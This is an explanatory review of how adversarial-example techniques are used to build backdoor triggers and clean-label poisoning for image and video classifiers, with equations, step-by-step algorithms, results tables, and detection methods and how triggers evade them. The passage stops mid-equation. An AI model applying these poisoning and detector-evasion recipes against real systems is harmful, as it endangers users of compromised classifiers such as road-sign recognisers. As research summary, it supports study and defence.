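# How adversarial-example techniques are reused to build backdoor triggers

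## Adversarial examples and backdoors: what each attack does

Adversarial examples and backdoors both let an attacker make a machine-learning model give wrong answers. Researchers have studied them mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters slightly at the time of use so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. A backdoor is a response that someone plants in a model during training and that stays dormant until a certain pattern or transformation, called the trigger, appears in the input. Research on the two began separately, but since 2018 researchers have repeatedly used methods for making adversarial examples to design triggers or to prepare the training images that plant a backdoor.

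A driverless car might use a classifier to sort photographs of road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The classifier's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. For a picture $x$, it computes a score for each class, $f_\theta(x)$, and its answer, $F_\theta(x)$, is the class with the highest score. A loss function $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how far those scores are from a given label $y$. The loss is near zero when the classifier confidently answers $y$ and large when it confidently answers something else. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the loss is low across a set of labelled pictures. A model trained normally on clean data is called a benign model.

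Suppose an attacker wants the car to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. An attacker who uses adversarial examples acts after training, when the classifier's parameters are fixed, and alters the picture. The attack succeeds if a small alteration changes the classifier's answer from "stop" to "speed limit" while a person would still see an ordinary stop sign. Attackers commonly use the classifier's parameters to find this alteration. If they don't have access to the parameters, they can often use a surrogate model, which they train or download to stand in for the victim model.

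A backdoor attacker acts earlier, by interfering with training. In the scenario described in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a user without much computing power sends a network design and a training set to an outside trainer, who returns the parameters. The user does not fully trust the trainer and accepts the model only if it reaches a set accuracy on held-out pictures. A malicious trainer must therefore return a classifier that does well on clean pictures the trainer has never seen, but labels a stop sign "speed limit" whenever the sign carries the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this full control, because the attacker can change the data, the labels, the loss function and the training settings. Under partial control, the attacker can influence only some of these, for instance by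 slipping altered pictures into a dataset that an honest trainer later uses.

Both attacks have been demonstrated on stop signs. Shortly before BadNets, Evtimov and colleagues designed stickers that made a network with no backdoor misread a stop sign, and the stickers needed patterns that worked against that network. Gu and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker can use a plain yellow square, because the attacker chooses the sticker freely and trains the network to react to it. They describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". They also expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because part of a neural network's purpose is to recognise some property of an input and treat inputs with that property specially.

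### The two problems side by side

Write $t$ for the attacker's target class, here "speed limit", $\delta$ for a change to the picture, and $T$ for the trigger as a function, which maps a clean picture to a triggered one. The two attackers then solve these problems:

$$\textbf{Adversarial example:}\quad \min_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

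$$\textbf{Backdoor:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j} L\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),\,t\big)$$

In the adversarial problem, $\theta$ is fixed and the attacker chooses $\delta$ to lower the loss for the label "speed limit" on one picture. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. An untargeted attacker, who wants any wrong answer, instead raises the loss on the true label. In the backdoor problem, the unknown is $\theta$. The first sum runs over clean training pictures with their own labels and keeps the classifier accurate. The second runs over the poisoned samples, which are training examples the attacker has altered to plant the backdoor. In Guo and colleagues' formulation, the two sums together are the ordinary training loss on a mixed dataset, so an attacker who controls only the data can leave the optimisation to an honest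 trainer. The poisoning ratio is the poisoned share of the training set.

A backdoor evaluation measures accuracy on clean pictures, which should stay close to that of a benign model, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues measure the success rate only on pictures from the other classes. If the target class is "speed limit", a triggered speed-limit sign classified as "speed limit" doesn't show that the trigger worked.

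*Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes both attacks using the same three conditions: the altered picture should resemble the clean one, the clean picture should still get its right label, and the altered picture should get the attacker's label. The conditions differ only in the model they apply to, which is benign for adversarial examples and corrupted for backdoors. In this scheme, a backdoor attack does not need a benign model as an input. However, an attacker who computes a trigger with adversarial methods does need one, or a surrogate, because the search for a perturbation has to run against some model.

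### Projected gradient descent and the budget

A digital colour picture stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8 in either direction, or about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. In the adversarial problem, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any one value. Since the cap applies to each value separately, the attacker may shift every value in the picture by the full 8.

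The standard way to search within such a budget is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark attack. For a chosen target class it goes as follows:

1. Start from the picture plus random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss towards the target class with respect to every pixel value. The gradient gives, for each value, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss.
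3. Move every value one fixed step in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all values with a nonzero gradient move equally far.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds the budget, cut it back to the limit (this is the projection), and return to the second step.

With $x^k$ for the picture after $k$ rounds, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

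$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^k),\,t)\big)\Big).$$

Mądry and colleagues state the untargeted version, which uses a plus sign and replaces $t$ with the true label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained against an attack with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. These steps can cover 14 levels, most of the 16-level band in which each value may move. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step from the clean picture. With a generous budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained digit classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%.

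The loss has many local optima, but an attacker gains little from restarting the search to look for a better one. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no method relying only on gradients would do much better, though isolated stronger solutions might exist.

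Adversarial training uses the same procedure as a defence. The trainer runs PGD on the training pictures and trains the model to label the perturbed versions correctly. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was 87.3% accurate on clean pictures and 50.0% accurate under a seven-step attack. When Mądry and colleagues instead computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy fell only to 64.2%. Perturbations computed on a surrogate model therefore still work, but they are weaker, which matters for a backdoor attacker who cannot access the victim's model.

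### One perturbation for many pictures

PGD as described produces a new $\delta$ for every picture. A trigger has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, which makes another kind of perturbation more interesting for backdoors. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern $v$ that makes a model misclassify most inputs to which it is added. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first demonstrated such patterns in 2017. In the notation used here, adapted from *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), $v$ must satisfy

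$$\lVert v\rVert_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[F_\theta(x+v)\neq F_\theta(x)\big] \ge \rho,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of natural pictures and $\rho$ is a share close to 1. The probability on the left is the fooling ratio. It counts changed answers, whether or not the original answer was right. A common choice is $p=\infty$, which is the cap on each pixel value explained above, with $\varepsilon = 10/255$. At its introduction the method reached fooling ratios between 77.8% and 93.3% on five well-known networks.

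A targeted universal perturbation pushes inputs into one class chosen by the attacker:

$$\lVert v\rVert_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[F_\theta(x+v)= t\big] \ge \rho.$$

The attacker computes $v$ once, from a sample of pictures and a model, and then only has to add it to each new picture. If the trigger is $T(x)=x+v$, the quantity in this condition is the same as the attack success rate, except that the attack success rate leaves out pictures already in the target class. In practice, $\theta$ belongs to a benign model in the condition and to a poisoned model in the attack success rate. A pattern that satisfies the condition on a benign model therefore already works as a trigger without any poisoning, so a high success rate after poisoning does not by itself show how much the poisoning added.

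### The BadNets patch

BadNets used much simpler triggers, small visible marks whose shapes did not depend on any model. Gu and colleagues first tested them on handwritten digits, using either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, where they had checked that the original images were always dark. They copied a random portion of the training images, added the mark to the copies, gave the copies the labels they wanted, and trained on the enlarged set. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the unpoisoned network, and the backdoored networks failed to produce the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Another version of the attack turned each digit into the next one up and worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The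 attack succeeded even when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

For road signs, the triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attack aimed to make the model classify stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger on the sign | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed-limit signs |
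|---|---|---|---|
| None (benign network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the averages that the poisoned networks would pass a validation test. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, which a user who checked each class separately might notice. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

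The researchers also ran an attack that made the poisoned network assign signs with the trigger, a yellow square, to a random wrong class. For this attack, they tested the square on a benign network as well. The benign network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on signs with the square, while the poisoned network's fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. The sticker alone does a little damage, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, but nearly all of the effect comes from training on poisoned data. The researchers also found groups of neurons in the poisoned network's last convolutional layer (the final stage of image processing before classification) that became active only when the trigger was present.

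### How the trigger changes the picture, and who writes the label

Later attacks use either additive or non-additive triggers. An additive trigger adds a pattern to the pixel values, as a universal perturbation does in $x+v$. Wu and colleagues also count weighted blends of the form $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)p$, where $p$ is the pattern and a larger $\alpha$ makes it fainter. A patch fits the same formula if $\alpha$ can vary by pixel, with a value of 0 under the sticker and 1 elsewhere. A non-additive trigger transforms the picture in some other way, such as changing its colours or style, altering an attribute like the age of a face, or moving pixels so that the image bends slightly. No fixed pattern describes such a change, because the difference between the clean and triggered pictures depends on what the picture shows. Such a trigger is called sample-specific.

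The other distinction is whether the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned samples. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker does. For the road-sign backdoor, the attacker adds the yellow square to a photograph of a stop sign and labels it "speed limit". The classifier is likely to learn the square because nothing else in the picture predicts that label, but anyone who looks at the photograph can see that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct, so the attacker adds the square to photographs of real speed-limit signs. Guo and colleagues link this distinction to who controls the labelling. In a clean-label attack, the legitimate trainer labels the data, so the attacker can only supply pictures for which the desired label is correct. These samples are harder to detect by inspection, but they are less effective at implanting the backdoor because the classifier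 can predict the label from the sign and ignore the square.

### What backdoor designers took from adversarial examples

BadNets, like many later attacks, can be exposed by its visible mark. Each picture may look harmless, but a person who scans the dataset could notice the same sticker appearing repeatedly under the same label. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason for the move to invisible triggers, which is where adversarial examples enter the design of backdoors. Their survey covers three families of attack: backdoors, adversarial examples, and weight attacks, in which the attacker alters the parameters of a finished model, sometimes by flipping bits in a device's memory. They judge that the three developed "almost independently", with a few interactions. The interactions they list between backdoors and adversarial examples are of two quite different kinds.

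Wu and colleagues think it obvious that adversarial examples inspired invisible and non-additive triggers, but they say this happened "without explicit claims", so the link is their own inference from the similarity between the methods. The dates are consistent with this for non-additive triggers. Adversarial examples that shift pixels instead of adding noise appeared in 2018, and WaNet, a backdoor that warps the image, followed in 2021. The inference is weaker for invisible triggers, because backdoor designers had their own reason to want triggers that people would overlook. Their survey also lists faint blending and steganography (hiding a message inside an image) as ways to conceal a trigger, and neither requires knowledge of adversarial examples.

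The other kind is direct reuse, in which the attacker runs an adversarial algorithm against a model and uses its output in the backdoor. The output can be the trigger itself, as in AdvDoor, a 2021 attack that adds a targeted universal perturbation to images. In clean-label attacks, the output can instead be noise in the poisoned training images, which suppresses the features that would otherwise let the model recognise the true class. Zhao and colleagues combined both forms in a 2020 attack on video classifiers. They adversarially perturbed videos of the target class, left the labels unchanged, and then added a universal perturbation as the trigger.

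## A universal perturbation as the trigger on relabelled images

The BadNets trigger was a plainly visible mark. In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) replaced it with a faint pattern, called a mask, spread over the whole picture. They built a patterned mask, which is made without using the model under attack, and an adaptive mask, which is a targeted universal perturbation computed on a model. The attacker adds either mask to pictures of one source class, such as "no entry" signs, and relabels them as the target class, such as "ahead only". Comparing the two masks therefore gives a first estimate of what the adversarial computation contributes.

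To make the patterned mask, the attacker divides the picture into small blocks, for example two by two pixels, and brightens the pixel at the same position in each block by a fixed amount. In most of the experiments, this amount was 10 levels out of 255. Liao and colleagues chose a regular grid because convolutional networks easily learn local patterns that repeat across a picture.

### Computing the adaptive mask

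The adaptive mask extends the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (posted in 2016, published in 2017), which pushes pictures of any class into any wrong class. Liao and colleagues needed to push pictures from one source class $c$ into one target class $t$. The attacker starts with an empty mask, $v=0$, a set of source-class pictures and a trained model, and proceeds as follows:

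1. Add the current mask to the next picture $x_i$. If the model already answers $t$, leave the mask as it is and go on to the next picture.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest further change $\Delta v_i$ that carries $x_i+v$ to the boundary of class $t$.
3. Add $\Delta v_i$ to the mask and cut the result back to the perturbation budget.
4. Go through the whole set again, up to a fixed number of passes.

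For the second step, Liao and colleagues adapted DeepFool, an earlier method for finding the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer. Write $f_t$ and $f_c$ for the model's scores for the target and source classes. One DeepFool step is

$$w=\nabla f_t(x)-\nabla f_c(x),\qquad r=\frac{|f_t(x)-f_c(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w.$$

The vector $w$ gives the direction in which the target score gains fastest on the source score. If the scores were linear, $r$ would be the shortest step to the point where they tie. For example, if the source class is ahead by 2 and $w$ has length 4, $r$ has length 0.5. Real scores are not linear, so the attacker recomputes $w$ at the new point and steps again. The sum of these steps is $\Delta v_i$.

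The update in the third step is

$$v \leftarrow P_\xi(v+\Delta v_i),\qquad \lVert v\rVert_\infty\le\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the budget and $P_\xi$ clips the mask to it, as the projection in PGD does. One mask can serve many pictures because the boundaries around different pictures have related shapes, which is what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred from the existence of universal perturbations.

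Clipping discards part of each change, so the finished mask may fail to move most pictures across the boundary. Liao and colleagues accepted this because training on relabelled pictures can teach the model to associate the mask with the target label. On models without a backdoor, a mask with a budget of 10 produced the target label for only 1.6% of pictures. An attacker who wants a trigger that works on every class can run a similar loop over pictures from the whole dataset, as *Universal Soldier* (2023) does to detect backdoors.

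### Injecting the pictures

The main experiments used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of small colour photographs in 43 classes. Liao and colleagues enlarged it to 247,884 pictures by rotating, rescaling and shifting the originals. They tried five pairs of source and target classes and averaged the results. In one setting, the attacker poisons the data with 4,000 to 10,000 altered pictures (1.7% to 4.7% of the data) before training starts. In the other, the victim has already trained a model on half of the data and updates it with the rest, and the attacker puts four to ten altered pictures in each batch of 128. The researchers measured the outcome after 250 such batches.

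The attacker's knowledge also varied across the experiments. With full knowledge, the attacker has both the training data and the existing model, and computes the mask on that model. With partial knowledge, the attacker has only one of the two. An attacker who has the data but no model trains a surrogate on it. With minimal knowledge, the attacker has neither and must collect similar pictures and train a surrogate on those. This attacker had a separate pool of pictures about a ninth the size of the victim's data, and the surrogate had a different design from the victim's network.

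| When and how many | Attacker has | Adaptive mask: success (accuracy lost, points) | Patterned mask: success (accuracy lost, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 4,000 | Neither | 88.1% (0.41) | 22.0% (0.84) |
| Before training, 10,000 | Neither | 91.6% (0.41) | 50.9% (0.36) |
| Before training, 4,000 | Data | 94.8% (0.20) | 72.1% (0.64) |
| Before training, 10,000 | Data | 97.6% (0.26) | 88.2% (0.82) |
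| Updating, 4 per batch | Neither | 85.1% (0.66) | 51.5% (1.95) |
| Updating, 10 per batch | Neither | 93.1% (1.16) | 80.6% (3.10) |
| Updating, 4 per batch | Data | 86.4% (0.50) | 50.7% (1.30) |
| Updating, 10 per batch | Data | 91.5% (0.72) | 87.7% (3.15) |
| Updating, 4 per batch | Data and model | 94.0% (0.32) | – |
| Updating, 10 per batch | Data and model | 96.0% (0.35) | – |

The main claim of Liao and colleagues is a success rate above 90% with around 1% of samples injected and less than 1% of accuracy lost, even for an attacker with minimal knowledge. The run that best fits this claim used six altered pictures per batch and, after 250 update batches, reached 90.0% success with a 0.67-point loss of accuracy. They report an injection rate of 1.4%, which appears to be the 1,500 altered pictures divided by all the data reserved for updating. Altered pictures made up nearly 5% of the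 data in those 250 batches.

Poisoning before training took more pictures. With minimal knowledge, the attacker needed 6,000 (2.8% of the training set), all with the same label, to exceed 90% attack success. Classes averaged about 5,000 pictures, so an injection of that size could double a class. Liao and colleagues argued that a defender who counts labels would have to know the true class frequencies, and that an attacker can keep the injection small.

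### What the adversarial computation adds

The adaptive mask had its largest advantage when the attacker knew least. With 4,000 pictures injected before training and minimal knowledge, it succeeded four times as often as the patterned mask. Access to the victim's data helped the patterned mask far more than it helped the adaptive mask. Liao and colleagues suggest that a network needs varied pictures to learn the patterned mask from scratch, whereas the adaptive mask is "implicitly recognized by the model already". With ten altered pictures per batch, an adaptive mask capped at 6 levels did about as well as a patterned mask of 10.

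Part of this advantage may not come from the direction of the perturbation. The patterned mask changes a quarter of the pixels and the adaptive mask changes nearly all of them, so under the same cap the adaptive mask can alter the picture much more in total. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) rebuilt both masks and measured a mean squared change of 48 for the adaptive one and 24 for the patterned one. The patterned mask was also a simple grid chosen by hand. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives a fixed pattern from the statistics of natural pictures, also without a model, though for attacks that leave labels unchanged. The patterned mask's results were also erratic. When the attacker had the training data, its success went from 72% to 63%, 93% and 88% as the number of injected pictures rose from 4,000 to 10,000. Averages over five class pairs can evidently vary a lot by chance, but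 the gaps of 35 to 66 points under minimal knowledge, before training, are too wide to attribute to chance.

In 2022, Phan, Xie and colleagues ran a closer control in *Invisible and Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Compressed Deep Neural Networks*, comparing a universal perturbation with a random pattern under the same cap of 8/255. Their attacker takes a trusted network, compresses it by deleting all but its largest weights, and plants the backdoor while retraining what remains. On traffic signs, with half the weights deleted, the universal perturbation succeeded 99.9% of the time and the random pattern 98.2%. With 99% deleted, they succeeded 98.9% and 47.5% of the time, and the network with the random trigger was also less accurate on clean pictures (90.8% against 93.5%). Phan and colleagues argue that a universal perturbation brings pictures close to the decision boundary, so a small network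 can learn the trigger without moving that boundary much. A large network has the capacity to learn a random pattern anyway.

The smaller experiments of Liao and colleagues fit this account. On handwritten digits, ten pictures altered with a patterned mask of a single level out of 255 gave nearly 100% success, so they did not try the adaptive mask there. On CIFAR-10, with a much deeper network, both masks exceeded 98% success and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. Each test covered only one pair of classes, but the results suggest that adversarial computation matters mainly when a trigger is hard to learn, because the network is small, the pictures are complicated or the attacker has little suitable data.

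Blurring also weakens the adaptive mask much more than the patterned mask. When Liao and colleagues blurred test pictures with a five-by-five filter, the success of an adaptive mask capped at 6 fell by 34.6%, while a patterned mask of 10 was almost unaffected. They attribute the fall to blurring damaging the structure that pushes pictures towards the target class, and they note that an attacker who expects blurring can blur the poisoned samples before injecting them. Guo and colleagues say that triggers of this kind work only in digital files. An attacker cannot stick one on a real sign the way Gu and colleagues stuck on their yellow note.

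### Searching for poison inside the network

Liao and colleagues also mentioned a defence that they called speculative and did not test. The defender would look in a deep layer of the network, where the target class might split into one cluster of genuine pictures and one of poisoned ones. Two groups published defences based on such differences between genuine and poisoned pictures the same year. In both, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and then examines, one label at a time, the activations, which are the numbers that a layer computes for each picture.

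Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in which the activations under one label are unusually spread out. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations for picture $i$ and $\hat R$ their average over the label. The defender subtracts the average from every picture's activations and finds the direction $u$ along which the results vary most (the top singular vector). Each picture then gets an outlier score,

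$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot u\big)^2.$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains from scratch. The number deleted is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples expected, so if an attacker could have planted at most 250 under a label, the defender deletes 375.

This works if the poisoned samples lie far enough from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that the direction $u$ separates the two groups when

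$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average activations of the clean and poisoned pictures, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ here is the poisoned share of the label. With 5% poisoned, the averages must lie about 11 standard deviations apart. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and its constants are loose.

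In CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues used a coloured pixel or a small shape as the trigger. Adding mislabelled plane images to the "bird" class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and a similar attack on the "cat" class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The method often removed every poisoned sample, but it failed when applied to raw pixels. They argue that because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, training amplifies it inside the network until the poisoned samples can be distinguished from the clean ones. Researchers still adapt the method; *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to models of program code.

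Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use the fact that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It labels a genuine speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a poisoned stop sign that label because of stop-sign features together with the sticker, so the two should have different activations. The defender takes the activations of the last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions, and divides them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

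The algorithm always returns two groups, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. One clue is their relative size, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a poisoned class split into a large group and a small one. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest treating scores above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 as suspicious. A slower test is to retrain without one group and see how the new network labels it. If the network labels most of the removed "speed limit" pictures as stop signs, they were probably poisoned. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with visible marks, k-means almost always separated more than 99% of the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

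### AdvDoor

*AdvDoor* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) used a targeted universal perturbation as the trigger to get past such detectors. According to Liu and colleagues, who reimplemented the attack, the attacker accumulates perturbations computed on individual pictures with DeepFool or another method, much as in the loop above, and then relabels the altered pictures. The backdoor succeeded about 98% of the time. Detection methods caught around 37% of the poisoned models and less than 29% of the poisoned data, compared with every poisoned model and more than 80% of the poisoned data when the trigger was a patch.

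Both detectors depend on the distance that training creates between poisoned and genuine pictures. A patch has no connection to the target class until the network learns one, so the network has to develop a separate response to it. A targeted universal perturbation already moves a picture's features towards the target class, so the network needs less of a separate response and the poisoned samples can end up among the genuine ones. In Tran and colleagues' condition, the difference between $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ shrinks, perhaps below what the method needs.

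Triggers found without any poisoning offer some support for this. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to sets of pictures with and without triggers found in ordinary models. The silhouette scores of the two groups overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets containing triggers. Since these models had not been trained to respond to the triggers, the result shows that adversarially found patterns can be hard to distinguish from clean data even without poisoned training. It does not show how far this remains true after poisoned training, and a detection rate of 37% for AdvDoor's models suggests that such training often makes the triggers easier to detect.

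### How visible the perturbation is, and a proposed repair

The AdvDoor trigger hid from a detector but was not hard for people to see. Liu and colleagues measured a mean squared change of 113 for AdvDoor and 48 for Liao and colleagues' adaptive mask, which correspond to typical changes of about 11 and 7 levels per pixel value. On a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, AdvDoor pictures scored 0.864 and adaptive-mask pictures 0.962.

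They also asked computer-science students to inspect altered pictures, some beside the originals and some alone. The students flagged 70% to 80% of pictures carrying noise-type backdoors, including both of these attacks, but on average only 49% to 61% of ordinary adversarial examples made of similar noise. They also wrongly flagged clean pictures, from 5% of those shown beside an identical original to 24% of those shown alone, so some of the detections were guesses. Liu and colleagues think the backdoors were flagged more often because a backdoor needs a pattern strong enough for a network to learn reliably, which raises the noise level.

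Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *A Gaussian Noise-Based Algorithm for Enhancing Backdoor Attacks*. They found AdvDoor's perturbation large and unstable, with uneven patterns that looked very different from one class to another. They attribute this to the search not controlling the direction of each step. To fix it, they add a little Gaussian noise (random values clustered around zero) each time the algorithm computes a perturbation for a picture. They argue that this keeps the steps closer to perpendicular to the decision boundary, which is the shortest way across.

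That argument is hard to reconcile with DeepFool, which their algorithm uses. DeepFool's step is already perpendicular to the boundary wherever the boundary is nearly flat, and random noise would tilt the step away from that direction. The noise may help for the other reason they give, by evening out extreme pixel values.

The altered trigger was harder to detect on average. Huang and colleagues ran activation clustering on ten class pairs from CIFAR-10 and averaged its precision (the share of flagged pictures that were poisoned), its recall (the share of poisoned pictures that were flagged) and a combination of the two. The average was 7.4% for the altered trigger and 20.5% for the plain universal perturbation, which is broadly in line with AdvDoor's own result for the plain version. Clustering caught almost all patch triggers. However, it detected something in six of the ten pairs with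 the altered trigger and in only three with the plain one.

Detection also depended on which classes the attacker chose. On traffic signs, Huang and colleagues sorted class pairs by whether the signs differed only in pattern or also in colour and shape. With some exceptions, the detector caught the poison more often when the two signs differed more. The researchers explain that moving an image to a less similar class requires a larger perturbation, which causes more unusual activations. An attack that makes one speed limit read as another is therefore easier to hide than one that makes a stop sign read as a speed limit.

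## Adversarial noise in correctly labelled training images

Relabelled pictures carry plainly wrong labels, and even a crude search can find some of them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, planted 100 relabelled pictures among the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and inspected the pictures in the poisoned set on which its loss was highest. The 300 with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned pictures, some of them plainly mislabelled.

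An attacker can avoid mislabelling pictures by adding the trigger only to those that already belong to the target class, but then the backdoor usually fails to form. Turner and colleagues put a black-and-white corner pattern on correctly labelled pictures. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class (1,250 pictures), the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. With relabelled pictures, about 75 were enough to create a backdoor. Each training step depends mostly on examples that the network still gets wrong, so once the network can predict the label from the picture's content, further training does little to teach it the corner pattern.

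### Making the picture harder to learn than the trigger

Turner and colleagues therefore spoiled the picture's own content with adversarial noise before adding the trigger. An attacker who makes an ordinary targeted adversarial example takes a picture of something else and lowers the loss towards the target class $t$. Here the picture $x$ already belongs to $t$, and the attacker raises that loss:

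$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,t\big).$$

The attacker then adds the trigger and submits the image with its correct label. The network $f_\theta$ is a surrogate, since the victim has not trained a model yet. Turner and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD against an adversarially trained surrogate, because large perturbations computed on such a network tend to resemble features of another class. A poisoned picture of a bird may then contain traces of a frog but still look like a bird to a person.

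They compared this with interpolation by a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The attacker finds the lists $z_1$ and $z_2$ that best reproduce a target-class picture and a picture from another class, and generates a picture from a point between them:

$$x=G\big((1-\tau)z_1+\tau z_2\big).$$

At $\tau=0$ the result is an approximate copy of the target-class picture, and a larger $\tau$ moves it towards the other class.

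With either method, larger changes made the attack more successful but the labels less believable. Turner and colleagues chose $\tau=0.2$ and a limit of 300 on the Euclidean length of the noise. Every picture they inspected at these settings still matched its label. Noise of length 300, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 5 levels.

At that budget, with 75 noisy pictures, or 1.5% of the target class, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. Without noise, it was ineffective with fewer than 300 pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures did not visibly change, except when the researchers poisoned the whole target class. The network then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every clean picture of that class.

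Noise worked better than interpolation, especially when the researchers allowed large changes. They suggest that interpolation did worse because it blurs the pictures. A blurry picture has few other features to use, so a network can classify it from a weak association between trigger and class, but that association is not enough on a sharp test picture from another class. Adversarial noise leaves strong features in the picture and makes some of them point to the wrong class, so the network has to learn to follow the trigger despite them, as it must at test time. A test with random Gaussian noise fits this explanation, since a little noise usually helped the attack but a lot made it ineffective.

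The training loss gives more direct evidence. In one run, Turner and colleagues poisoned 300 automobile pictures and tracked the network's loss on them with and without the trigger. With the trigger, the loss was similar to that on clean pictures and often lower. Without it, the loss stayed high to the end of training, so the network had not learned to recognise these automobiles from their content.

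The attack also had to withstand data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that most trainers apply to their images. Augmentation made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but when the researchers copied the trigger into all four corners, augmentation increased the success rate, perhaps because it made the images harder to learn. They also made the trigger fainter, changing pixel values by 16 levels, which meant poisoning about 300 images instead of 75. The attacker can still use the full-contrast trigger at test time. Wherever the faint trigger had worked on more than 20% of test images, the full-contrast one worked on nearly all of them. Several later attacks also use a stronger trigger at test time, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

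### A universal trigger and noise together, on video

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested the method of Turner and colleagues on harder data. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 30% of the target class in every test, with a trigger that covered 1% of the image. The attack success rate was 78.2% on CIFAR-10, 43.7% on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes and a tenth as many pictures in each) and 25.2% on ten classes of larger photographs. On UCF-101, a set of short videos of 101 kinds of human action, it was 1.1%, but it reached 47.2% on ten of those classes. They attribute the decline to the larger inputs, the higher resolution and the small number of examples per class.

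Their own attack uses adversarial methods in two separate places. One is the trigger, a square patch in the bottom right corner that they optimise against a model trained on clean videos. With $m$ marking the patch area and $p$ the pattern inside it, they solve

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_i L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\,x_i+m\,p),\,t\big)$$

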